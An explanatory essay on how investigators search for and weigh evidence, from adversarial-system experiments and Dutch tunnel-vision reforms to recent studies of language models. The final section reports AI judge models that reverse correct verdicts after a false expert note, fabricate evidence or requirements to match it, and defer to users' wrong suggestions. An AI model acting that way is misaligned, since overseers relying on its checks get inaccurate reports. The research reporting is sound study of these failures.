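In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied the search for facts. They asked 104 first-year law students to prepare a similar case, about a man who had stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down. Each student had five opportunities to buy facts with points, which the students believed would affect their pay. The price of each new fact rose as they bought more.

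Half of the students represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The other half had to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters told the students which kind of opponent they faced. They also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student bought would favour his side.

When only a quarter of the facts were favourable, partisan students bought about 26 facts on average and neutral students bought about 20. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the difference was not significant.

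The partisans then told the judge almost nothing that hurt their client, while the neutral students passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found. Lind and colleagues paired the students to see what a judge would hear from both sides. The table gives the approximate share of facts favouring one party. In the mixed pairs, that party is the partisan's client.

| Share among the facts found | Two neutral lawyers | One partisan, one neutral | Two partisans |
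|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

The judge received about the same number of different facts, between 18 and 20, under every arrangement, but having two partisans made a lopsided case look more even.

The number of facts each side bought explains most of this. Partisans who faced each other bought 27.5 facts on average when they were losing and 17 when they were winning. If a quarter of the loser's facts and three-quarters of the winner's favoured the side that bought them, the loser would have about 7 favourable facts and the winner about 13, so the weaker side would supply about 35 per cent of the total. Its share would have been only 29 per cent if the winner had bought as many facts as a neutral student in the same position (22.5). More than half of the help to the weaker side may therefore have come from the stronger side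 stopping early, although the difference between partisans and neutrals on the winning side was not statistically significant.

Lind and colleagues saw the shift as protection against sampling error, in which the first facts found happen to misrepresent the whole. In that case, extra work by the losing side brings the evidence closer to the truth. But if the first facts are representative, the same work makes a strong case look weaker than it is. The extra work also helps whichever side is behind, which may be an innocent suspect or prosecutors with a weak case, like those who found new witnesses against Guy Paul Morin after a Canadian jury had acquitted him.

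Damaska described other ways partisan lawyers can distort the facts. A lawyer who prepares a witness shows what he hopes to hear, and the witness may fill gaps in memory to match and later sincerely remember the additions as true. Hostile questioning can make a truthful witness look unreliable. Some relevant facts suit neither side, so nobody mentions them. He thought continental proceedings probably bring out somewhat more information, though it may be less reliable. The 1973 experiment could not detect most of these effects, because the students bought statements that questioning could not change.

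### An investigator paid by results

The neutral students had no stake in the verdict. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole analysed mathematically what happens when an investigator's reward does depend on the decision. In their model, someone must choose option A, choose option B or leave things as they are. Evidence for only one option justifies choosing it. If there is evidence for both, or for neither, things should stay as they are. The employer can't see how hard an investigator searches and can pay only according to the final decision.

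Suppose one person investigates both sides. Paying for "no change" would reward an investigator who had done nothing, so the employer has to pay a bonus when A or B wins. But once the investigator has found evidence for A, finding evidence for B would cancel it and cost him the bonus. He therefore has little reason to look for evidence for B, and good reason to hide any he finds.

Suppose each search costs the investigator 6 and finds evidence 40 per cent of the time. If he searches only one side, he earns the bonus in 40 per cent of cases. If he searches both and reports honestly, he earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens in 48 per cent of cases. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 75 to cover its cost.

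If the employer instead hires an advocate for each side and pays each one only if his side wins, an advocate who doesn't search never wins. If both search, each wins in 24 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.6), so a bonus of 25 is enough to make searching worthwhile. In the 16 per cent of cases where evidence exists on both sides and both searches succeed, each advocate is glad to report what he has found, whereas the lone investigator would have to give up 75 to report both findings.

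This argument assumes that an investigator's reward depends on how the case ends. An employer who could reward an investigator for each useful document, whichever side it helped, would not need advocates. French investigating judges draw a salary, so the model applies to them only to the extent that their reputation depends on how their cases end. It may apply better to a judge who has already had a suspect jailed, since strong evidence in the suspect's favour would then embarrass him. Advocates also hide evidence, and an adversarial system can correct for this only if the opponent can find what was hidden, which Canadian defence lawyers sometimes could not.

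### When one side is hiding something

In 2000, Block, Parker and colleagues published *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, an experiment using disputes that each had a right answer. The party who deserved to lose held hidden information that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled all the evidence and questioning, and a referee only listened and decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled both the questioning and the decision, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the outcome. This referee was much closer to Damaska's active judge.

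When the deserving party knew nothing about the hidden information, the inquisitorial version was better at revealing it and led to more accurate decisions. When he had a clue to what his opponent was hiding, the adversarial version did better on both measures. A likely reason is that a party with a clue knows what to ask, while one without a clue gains little from controlling the questioning.

Morin's lawyers had no leads pointing to the fibre contamination. Disclosure rules can supply such leads, so they may matter as much as the right to cross-examine. Several Outreau suspects did have leads, such as the bailiff's work diaries, but they depended on the investigating judge to follow them up. The experiment suggests that a suspect who knows where to look loses the most when someone else controls the search. But the experiment used short disputes between two parties, not criminal investigations.

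Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that when the decisive fact in a dispute never came out, adversarial referees were more inclined than inquisitorial ones to divide the stake equally. A judge in doubt about a criminal charge cannot compromise in this way, and must either convict or acquit.

### Search, bias and accuracy

The finding on search may not hold for lawyers with many clients. Diamond and Zeisel noted that each law student had only one case. An overworked public defender with an unpromising case might turn to more winnable ones or seek a plea bargain. The suspects who most needed the extra effort would then not receive it. Diamond and Zeisel proposed testing this by giving each participant several cases of varying strength.

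The evidence that adversarial procedure reduces bias still comes largely from the 1972 study of students. Engel (2022) cites only that study for the claim in the fact-finding section of *Judicial Decision-Making*, his survey of experiments. More recent work has concentrated on the lawyers. Engel cites an experiment in which people randomly assigned to represent one side became partisan while believing they were impartial. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, likewise argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how people interpret evidence. These findings don't contradict Fuller, who wanted the judge, not the lawyers, to keep an open mind. They are more troubling for prosecutors, who must decide whether to charge a suspect before any neutral judge has heard the case.

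Neither system was generally more accurate in the experiments, and theoretical work suggests the same. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that weighs each side's most favourable evidence with one that takes the average of a neutral sample. In the model, the parties have the advantage of knowing more and the inquisitor that of being impartial, and neither court does better in all circumstances. Another model, in *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb and Ganglmair), finds that adversarial decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely account, much as the pairs of partisan students favoured the weaker side. This bias disappears as the evidence grows or the court gets better at telling the accounts apart. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi) shows that cross-examination can make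 decisions worse if it lacks proper safeguards.

Damaska had proposed a more direct test of accuracy. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a drunk driver killing someone, and list every fact visible in the film. Viewers would testify at mock trials under both systems, before judges with and without a bias towards guilt. Perhaps one of the witnesses would lie. The researchers could then check each judge's findings against the film. To test for what went wrong at Outreau, they would also have to let one person choose the witnesses and question them for months before the trial.

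## Debiasing techniques for investigators and how well they work

An opposing lawyer costs money and often arrives when the case file is nearly complete. Debiasing techniques are meant to provide some of the same benefit earlier, through the investigators themselves or their colleagues. Researchers have mostly tested them by having people read a short case and rate the suspect's guilt or choose what to ask next. A change in those answers is a good sign, but it doesn't show that detectives who used the technique would arrest fewer innocent people.

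### Arguing against one's own theory

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston published a test of a technique they called "considering the opposite". Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People usually find more faults in the study they dislike and end up more convinced of what they already thought. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, made no real difference. The researchers told other students to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite, and these students did not show the bias.

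The French investigating judge's duty to look for evidence of both guilt and innocence tells judges what attitude to have, but gives them no specific steps to follow. *Have you considered the opposite?* (Fahsing, Rachlew and May, 2023) applies a more specific instruction, to consider the opposite, to criminal investigation.

In the experiments where students named a suspect partway through a police file, O'Brien asked some of them to write down why their suspect might be the wrong one, and this made them less biased. Others had to name additional suspects, and they stayed as biased as students who had named only the first. A person can name more suspects without looking again at the evidence against the first, but has to go back to the evidence to find a reason for doubt.

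*Reducing tunnel vision with a pen‐and‐paper tool* describes an experiment with a similar result. Participants read a case and formed an impression of the suspect's guilt. Telling some of them about an alternative scenario in which he was innocent did not by itself reduce tunnel vision. Others had to fill in a form that made them weigh every piece of evidence under both scenarios, and this did reduce it. The form makes people consider how likely the evidence would be if the suspect were innocent, which is the half of the likelihood ratio that investigators tend to leave out.

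Asking for too many counterarguments can backfire. In a 2002 study of hindsight bias, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more certain that the actual outcome had been inevitable. They seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that few alternatives existed. A detective who struggles to fill a long form with reasons the suspect could be innocent might likewise conclude that the suspect must be guilty.

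Lower guilt ratings may also mean that a technique has made people more lenient, not more accurate. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test the same technique on people reading a case with strong evidence against a guilty suspect, and check that their ratings stayed high.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, developed a more elaborate method for intelligence analysis. Analysts list all the plausible hypotheses and evidence, and mark whether each piece of evidence fits or conflicts with each hypothesis. They then prefer the hypothesis with the fewest conflicts, not the one with the most support.

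Suppose someone emptied an office safe at night. The police suspect an employee who was dismissed a week earlier and kept his key. The cleaner also has a key.

| Evidence | Dismissed employee | Cleaner | Outside burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody forced the door | fits | fits | conflicts |
| The employee denies it | fits | fits | fits |
| The thief used an alarm code introduced after the dismissal | conflicts | fits | conflicts |
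| A neighbour saw a man who looked like the employee | fits | conflicts | conflicts |
| **Conflicts** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

The matrix shows that the denial is useless because it fits every column. It also draws attention to the alarm code, which a detective focused on the employee might have explained away. But the employee and the cleaner tie in the count, because it gives every conflict equal weight.

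Likelihood ratios can separate the two suspects. Suppose the thief would have known the new code in 5 of 100 cases if he was the employee and in 90 of 100 if he was the cleaner. The thief's knowledge of the code then favours the cleaner by 18 to 1. If the neighbour would report such a man in 60 of 100 cases when the employee was guilty and in 20 of 100 when the cleaner was, the sighting favours the employee by 3 to 1. Together, the two items favour the cleaner by 6 to 1 if both suspects were equally likely at the start.

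Tests of the method have been disappointing. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem to solve, after training some of them in the method. The trained analysts did not follow all of its steps. Evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and some evidence suggested that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested a version that the British government taught its analysts. Confirmation bias and order effects were as common with the method as without it. In the earlier experiment by Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, the method reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis.

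Lawyers have not done better at testing a theory by trying to disprove it. In *Facilitating falsification in legal decision making* (2021), Maegherman, van Koppen and colleagues studied how judges handle exonerating evidence and what might lead them to use this method. In a related experiment, Maegherman taught the method to some law students and told others about biases in general. When the students then chose which questions to ask about a case, both groups preferred questions about incriminating information.

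Lenz and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that a failed test can also mean there was too little bias to remove. That can't explain the law students' result, since they were clearly biased. One likely weakness is that the analyst who fills in the matrix also decides what goes into it. A detective who already believes the employee is guilty may mark the alarm code as "fits" because a former colleague could have told the employee the new one.

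### Controlling what forensic examiners see

A fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed may see a match in a blurred print. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years before in a real case, but described it as the pair from a notorious FBI misidentification. Four of the five no longer reported a match.

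Dror and others proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene print and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may later revise this description but must record the change. Someone else withholds facts irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession or a criminal record.

Unlike the other techniques, this one doesn't ask anyone to resist a bias. It also keeps pieces of evidence independent. If a confession helped to produce a fingerprint match, a court that relies on both is counting the confession twice.

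The evidence for unmasking comes mostly from experiments showing that irrelevant information sways examiners, rather than from counts of the errors laboratories avoided after adopting it. Unmasking also has limits, because a pathologist may need to know where a body lay, and a lead detective has to see all the evidence. But the psychologists in the Outreau case could have worked this way. Burgaud could have had a second expert assess the children without reading the first expert's report.

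### Training and checklists

Training is the cheapest remedy and the most popular, as the Canadian inquiries showed. In one of the better field tests, published in 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge studied business students who took a single training session against confirmation bias, either before or after solving a seemingly unrelated business case. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students trained beforehand were less likely to choose the bad option that the early information favoured. This shows that training can carry over to a task where nobody mentions bias, but the students had not committed themselves to a suspect and had no colleagues to please.

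*The Making of an Expert Detective* calls education and training a solid foundation for detectives' expertise. But all the participants in its two experiments leaned towards explanations that assumed a crime and a guilty person, and even extensively trained experts struggled to identify every competing explanation.

With a checklist, people at least see the reminder while they work. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2021) published one on thinking in scenarios. In it, TNO describes errors such as keeping a belief that no longer has a basis and giving way to the majority. It also advises teams to let an independent outsider contradict them, and notes that this can be useful at any stage of an investigation. The Dutch police had already been trying this approach for about fifteen years.

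### The Schiedam murder

On 22 June 2000 a man attacked two children in a park in Schiedam, near Rotterdam. He killed a ten-year-old girl, but her friend, an eleven-year-old boy, survived. In September Kees B., a passing cyclist who had called the police for the boy, confessed under questioning but withdrew the confession a day later. The boy's description of the attacker didn't fit him, and neither did DNA found on the girl. An appeal court nevertheless sentenced him to 18 years in 2002. In 2004 it emerged that another man, Wik H., was the killer. By then Kees B. had spent more than four years in a cell.

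Posthumus (2005) evaluated the case for the heads of the prosecution service. He identified tunnel vision as one of the main causes of the conviction and warned that people who work on a case for a long time can lose their objectivity. His report also covers doubts inside the national forensic institute. The DNA evidence should have made the investigators reconsider, but they had a confession and found ways to keep believing it.

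The justice minister accepted the recommendation that police and prosecutors be required to organise contradiction. In November 2005 the police, prosecutors and forensic institute presented a joint reform programme. Most of its measures against tunnel vision applied to the teams of around 25 detectives that investigate killings and other very serious crimes.

In each team, an analyst had to write out alternative scenarios and try to refute them, and another official had to check that the leaders' decisions were consistent. The file had to include exonerating evidence. The programme also introduced critical review (*tegenspraak*), in which a reviewer from outside the team reads the file and decision log and challenges the team leader. This review was compulsory for intentional killings and for serious sexual offences that caused public alarm.

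### What the reviewers achieved

Salet and Terpstra (2013), in *Tegenspraak bij de politie*, analysed 26 of these reviews and interviewed people in the Dutch police. They found that reviewers faced a dilemma between distance and involvement. Reviewers who stay away from the team keep an independent view but may know too little to challenge it, while those who get close enough to understand the case risk coming to see it as the team does. The reviews had concrete but usually limited effects on investigations. Salet and Terpstra still recommended continuing them, despite the scarce police time they took.

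That is better evidence than a laboratory rating, because the reviewers changed something in real investigations. But it doesn't show whether any innocent person avoided arrest or conviction as a result.

Liedenbaum, de Poot and colleagues published a larger government study, *Focus in de opsporing*, in 2015. They visited three of the ten Dutch police units and three prosecutors' offices, observed investigations and held 64 interviews and conversations. One police unit used reviewers in nearly every large case. The other two used them only in exceptional cases, and one of those units had turned the rule into "no review, unless". A team leader there couldn't remember any review in the past year.

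The main reason was workload. One team leader said that a proper review was a full day's job and practically needed a second team. The people qualified to review were mostly other team leaders, who had their own murder cases. One was running three large investigations at the time. Another remembered a senior detective who refused to tolerate a reviewer, so the reviewer gave up.

The two units had informal substitutes. In one, team leaders met every two weeks and questioned each other about their cases. In the other, the head of investigations contacted each leader regularly. These checks are better than nothing, but each leader chooses what to report, and a leader with tunnel vision will describe the case as he sees it. The French detention judges had a similar problem because they heard about suspects from the officials who wanted them jailed.

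Even in the unit that used reviewers routinely, their approaches varied. In one case the reviewer and the team leader agreed not to examine the evidence in depth, to avoid a "shadow investigation", and discussed the scenarios and the leader's own role instead. In two others the reviewer asked harder questions about the evidence, including whether a particular person should count as a suspect. Some team leaders valued being able to discuss pressure from their superiors or friction within the team. This support is useful, but a reviewer who becomes the leader's confidant may find it harder to say that the leader suspects the wrong person. The unit had noticed that its reviews were becoming too internal and had arranged to exchange reviewers with a neighbouring unit.

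Prosecutors hardly used critical review. They preferred the "reflection chamber", introduced under a later programme in 2010, where a prosecutor can discuss a dilemma with colleagues who are not involved in the case, and they found it less threatening. Some never went, though. Attendance depends largely on the prosecutor's own initiative, and those most certain of their case have the least reason to ask for a meeting.

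According to Liedenbaum and colleagues, the programme made police more aware of tunnel vision and prosecutors more open about their doubts. Scenarios that might clear the suspect were given more attention in case files. But decisions became slow, and some teams kept an investigation broad for too long for fear of entering "the wrong tunnel". Some interviewees thought the danger was now greater in cases just below the threshold for a large team, which had none of these safeguards.

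### Why nobody knows whether it prevented wrongful convictions

In 2010 the police reported that the programme had considerably reduced the risk of tunnel vision. The 2015 study made no such claim. Nobody had measured how common tunnel vision was before the reforms, there was no control group, and a wrongful conviction is usually known for certain only when a court convicts someone else.

Known wrongful convictions would be few even with good records. Suppose 300 large investigations a year lead to three wrongful convictions, and a fifth of these eventually come to light. That makes six known cases in ten years, or three if critical review prevented half of them. A fall from six to three could easily happen by chance, so after a decade a country might still be unable to prove that a very successful programme had worked.

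Researchers could learn more by measuring earlier steps in an investigation. The police could choose at random which of the cases just below the threshold get a reviewer. People who didn't know which cases had a reviewer could then check whether the team had tested the main suspect's alibi, followed up other suspects and ordered the obvious laboratory tests. The differences between the three police units might have allowed a rougher comparison, but the 2015 study did not include one.

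The government loosened the rule instead. In *Brief van de minister van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2015), the Ministerie van Veiligheid en Justitie wrote that the head of the detective department and a senior prosecutor would now decide together, a few days after an investigation began, whether it needed a reviewer. The minister wanted more flexibility because large investigations had become more common and more complex. But a few days is early to judge the risk. In the Schiedam case, the confession that misled the team came more than two months after the murder.

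Some researchers doubt that tunnel vision should have been the priority. For *Investigating decision-making mechanisms and biases in Dutch criminal investigation teams*, Groenendaal and Helsloot had ten Dutch leadership teams work through a case in a serious game. Crisislab's *Slimmere opsporing* (2022), from the same research group, reports that the group's earlier work on tunnel vision had revealed other predictable pitfalls in how detectives and their managers make choices. It argues that police should investigate ten cases quickly, take six to court and win five convictions, rather than spend the same effort on one case that is almost certain.

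That would solve more crimes, and the argument is a fair reply to anyone who ignores the resources that review takes. It also relies on the court to recognise the weak case among the six, and in Schiedam two successive courts failed to spot one. The group tried for four years to change how detectives choose what to investigate, but its proposals met much the same resistance from entrenched habits as the reviewers had.

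### Assigned and sincere dissent

Critical review involves assigning someone to object. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic works as well as a colleague who really disagrees. In experiments published in 2001, she and her colleagues had small groups discuss a personal injury case. In some groups one member sincerely held a minority view, while in others a member argued the same view as an appointed devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions, whereas the devil's advocate tended to make them think of more arguments for what they already believed.

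Nemeth's team also tested devil's advocates who actually held the view they were assigned to argue, and the group knew this. These advocates still had less effect than a dissenter nobody had appointed. One explanation is that people don't feel they have to answer someone who is only doing a job. They may also feel that they have considered the other side because they listened politely.

These groups discussed facts that the experimenters had given them. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) studied the search for information, which is closer to an investigation. They put 201 employees and managers into groups to make a business decision. Groups whose members disagreed at the start looked for information in a more balanced way. A devil's advocate also reduced the bias, but by less. An appointed critic therefore seems worth having when nobody on the team has real doubts.

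Dutch reviewers fall between the two. They are appointed, but they don't have to argue that the suspect is innocent, so when one of them objects, the team leader has reason to think the objection is sincere. Sincerity isn't enough, however, if the investigator can ignore the objections, as Burgaud could when several colleagues sincerely objected to his methods at Outreau.

A leader can find out which detectives have doubts by collecting written opinions before he announces his own view. He can then ask a doubter to lead the search for contrary evidence, since an organisation can't order people to disagree sincerely. If he opens the meeting with his own view, he may never hear about those doubts.

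## How language models weigh evidence when they investigate

In 2026 police mostly used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write up evidence that officers had already gathered. ABC 10 News' *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments that do this. News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026) reports that officers in several New Jersey towns draft incident reports with AI. Police in New Jersey's Cape May County went further and used AI to look for clues detectives might have missed in the decades-old disappearance of an eleven-year-old boy.

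The police watchdog for England and Wales is investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the officer allegedly let Microsoft's Copilot assistant make decisions in criminal cases.

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that language models could do for police in England and Wales within five years, and 17 risks. The tasks include summarising intelligence, searching video, translating interviews, suggesting questions for a witness, turning an interview into a statement and writing the case summary that prosecutors read before deciding whether to charge. One task is to find passages in which witnesses corroborate each other, but none is to find contradictions between witnesses or evidence that points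 to someone other than the suspect.

Language models have already introduced errors into police work. In a trial by Hertfordshire police, a model added a description of a woman's height and hair to a witness statement, although nobody had described her in the interview. West Midlands Police relied partly on inaccurate intelligence when it decided to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match in 2025. The chief constable later wrote that one error had come from Copilot, not from a Google search as the force had believed.

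An AI investigator would do more than these tools. It would choose what evidence to gather, gather it and report a conclusion. Researchers have tested models on parts of this work using number puzzles, invented archives, accident reports and a detective game. These tasks have known answers, so errors are easy to count, but they lack frightened witnesses and suspects who may be lying.

### The model's own first guess

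Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave Wason's number puzzle to eleven models, counting three Qwen models twice, with and without the step-by-step reasoning that many models now write before they answer. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess at the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether the numbers fitted the actual rule. Each model played 80 games with various rules.

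Every model proposed more sets that fitted its guess than sets that clashed with it. The ratio of clashing to fitting sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. These ratios were closer to the 0.24 of Wason's students whose first answer was wrong than to the 1.79 of those whose first answer was right. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the rule in 73 per cent of games, and the worst in 6 per cent. Of Wason's 29 students, 21 (72 per cent) eventually succeeded, but the rules were different, so the similarity to Gemini's rate means little.

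Reasoning raised the success rates of all three Qwen models without making their tests less one-sided. The largest model's success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. It may have drawn better conclusions from each answer, but it was no more likely to seek a "no" answer.

Two instructions helped the model, both designed by psychologists for people. The first was to pick one property of the last set it had proposed and propose a set with the opposite property. The second was to discover two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for all the others, so that a set that got a "no" became an example of the second rule.

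Jhaveri and colleagues report that success rose from 42 to 56 per cent on average, which matches the results for the six models that reasoned before answering. The other five averaged 19 per cent without help, 25 per cent with the first instruction and 13 per cent with the second. An instruction to look for counterexamples seems to require a model that can work out what a counterexample would be.

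Training can make the habit last without the instruction. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen models on tests the models had proposed while following the first instruction. The models then did better at the number puzzle and at a different puzzle about which objects switch on a machine. The smallest model also became better at correcting its own mathematics, solving 60 per cent of the problems in one competition set after five retries, compared with 33 per cent before the training. None of these models were the newest when the work was published, so the results can't show how strong the habit is today.

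Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They invented small archives about fictional people and events, so no model could answer from memory. To answer a question, a model had to search the archive and choose which documents to open.

In one experiment, asking models to state a hypothesis before searching had smaller and less consistent effects than a suggestion from the user. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models were guessing blindly about fictional people, while a detective's first theory is usually based on some evidence.

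A record of wasted work had a clearer effect. Xiao and Yu began some trials with ten fabricated searches, presented as the model's own, along a route that led nowhere. Other trials began with an equally long record of irrelevant searches. They measured whether the model later switched to a productive route. Qwen3-Next always switched when it had no history, but it switched in 87 per cent of trials after the irrelevant searches and in 23.5 per cent after the dead end. Opus 5 switched 15 percentage points less often after a dead end than after irrelevant searches, and GPT-5.6 Sol 5 points less often. One of the nine models tested, MiniMax M2.5, showed no effect.

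Whether the record described the work as the model's own or as a previous assistant's made no detectable difference. In the Swedish experiment, by contrast, judges who had ordered detention themselves later convicted more often than judges who learned that a colleague had ordered it. Pride or embarrassment could explain the judges' behaviour but is unlikely to explain the models'. Giving the case to a second copy of the model would therefore help little if that copy also received the first one's notes.

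### Suggestions from a user or a reviewer

The next experiment resembles the work of the French reviewing judges, who received a file together with a colleague's conclusion. Companies increasingly use one model to judge whether another has completed a task, and give the judging model tools to check for itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such judging models on five collections of tasks, including repairing software and moving records between databases. Each model first assessed the work three times, and the majority result counted as its verdict. It then assessed the same work three more times with an added note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

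The false note led a judge to reverse up to 40 per cent of the verdicts it had previously got right. In one case, the task was to move 200 database rows. The judge checked the database and confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still marked the work as failed.

Brown and colleagues sorted the failures into three types, using a panel of three models that compared each judge's work with and without the note:

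- **Over-trust.** The judge investigated about as thoroughly as before, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then reversed it to agree with the expert.
- **Hallucination.** It made up evidence, or a requirement that was never part of the task, to justify the expert's verdict.
- **Under-investigation.** It searched less than before and stopped at the first sign that the expert was right.

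Over-trust made up 75 per cent of the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and 67 per cent of those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two smaller models, from other developers, had a more even mix of failures. Unlike the judges at Douai, who could cite their deadlines, the Claude models had the time and tools to check, and they deferred even though they usually did check.

More capable judges were no less likely to change a correct verdict. The two Claude models were somewhat more likely to do so when they had investigated for longer, though the correlations were weak (about 0.2). This may be because difficult cases take longer to investigate and their verdicts are easier to overturn. Neither Claude model was the newest of its kind by then.

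A note asserting that the work had a fault swayed Sonnet 4.6 much more than a note asking it to check for one, and "definitely" swayed it more than "might". An expert's opinion had more influence than another model's. A casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work still overturned about one correct verdict in ten. In four of the five collections, the judges were easier to persuade to condemn good work than to approve bad work.

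Some deference is sensible, because an expert's opinion is evidence. In this experiment the note always contradicted the judge's own verdict, so it was right whenever the judge had been wrong. It led Sonnet 4.6 to correct 30 per cent of its mistakes, but also to reverse 18 per cent of its correct verdicts. With a one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts, it corrected only 12 per cent of its mistakes and reversed 5 per cent of its correct verdicts. At these rates, a judge that is right in 80 of 100 cases on its own would be right in about 72 with the note, and about 78 with the note and the warning. Leaving out the note would have been better still, though in practice some notes are worth reading.

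Xiao and Yu tested a gentler suggestion, in which the user named a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. Accuracy fell by 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 43.5 for the faster GPT-5.6 Luna. Four other models lost between 15 and 34 points, while Opus 5 and two Claude Sonnet models had no measurable loss. Capability alone doesn't explain these differences, because Sol was the stronger GPT model but lost about as much accuracy as Luna.

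The models also failed at different stages. Sol and Luna found less of the contrary evidence. Luna tended to put the suggested name into its searches, so the keyword search returned documents that mentioned it. Qwen3-Next usually had the contrary documents in its results but often didn't open them. MiniMax mostly opened them, but still followed the user in up to 45 per cent of the cases where it did.

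Instructing models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis had mixed results. Qwen3-Next opened contrary evidence 22.5 points more often and became 23 points more accurate. GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate while opening hardly any more contrary evidence. MiniMax opened more of it and became 10.5 points less accurate. The French duty to look for evidence of innocence has a similar weakness, since a judge can collect the evidence and still discount it.

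Claude models resisted the unsure user's suggestion in this experiment but followed the confident expert's in the other. The tasks and model versions also differed, but Brown and colleagues' finding about wording suggests that the difference between the suggestions was part of the reason. Neither result purely measures confirmation bias, because a model may follow a suggestion after coming to believe it or because its training has made it agreeable, and both can produce the same wrong verdict.

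### The order of the evidence

An investigator can also anchor on whatever happens to be at the top of the file. Xiao and Yu had the search tool return the same three documents in two different orders. One document supported the right answer, one supported a wrong answer, and one was irrelevant. The table shows the rise in wrong answers when the misleading document came first. In a separate test, the models received all the relevant documents in full at the start and did no searching.

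| Model | While searching (percentage points) | Everything supplied (percentage points) | Declined to choose while searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

The contrast is striking, but the comparison isn't clean because the models could make only three moves while searching, enough for one search and two documents. A model that opened both relevant documents had one supporting each answer and no way to break the tie. The full set in the published example contained three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. GLM-5 looks resistant largely because it nearly always declined to choose, which was a reasonable response to a tie. The first document had the most influence when a model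 chose an answer despite having seen too little evidence to decide.

The models also erred for different reasons here. Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it had opened the document supporting the right one, but did so in 43 per cent of the 142 where it had not, so it needed to read more before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong answer in 69 per cent of trials even after opening the right document, so it needed to weigh what it had read differently. Newer and larger models were not consistently better, since Opus 5 had a bigger order effect than the small Haiku 4.5.

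Other researchers have found order effects when models are given evidence rather than searching for it. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models received evidence in stages and gave the probability that they would convict. That probability depended on whether strong or weak evidence came first, even when the researchers told the models to update by the rules of probability. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a model with a standard statistical method on the same data and found that the order of the data could change the model's conclusion but not the statistical method's.

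Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that changing the order of two options changed the choices of three older models in 30 to 66 per cent of comparisons. Telling the models not to rely on position substantially reduced a related tendency to pick the first answer to an opinion question. Similar warnings made the models slightly worse at problems involving anchoring and other errors of judgment.

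Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured how much each piece of evidence changed a model's confidence in a hypothesis. Models read up to sixteen results from real biology experiments, one at a time, and after each one gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. The factor by which the odds changed is the likelihood ratio the model implicitly gave that result.

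Every model overreacted to evidence, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was a Qwen model that answered without reasoning, whose changes were about eight times too large on the researchers' logarithmic scale. A result that should have multiplied the odds by 1.3 multiplied them by about 7.5. An investigator like this would treat a weak early clue as a strong one, much as Lambert did with the handwriting reports in the Villemin case.

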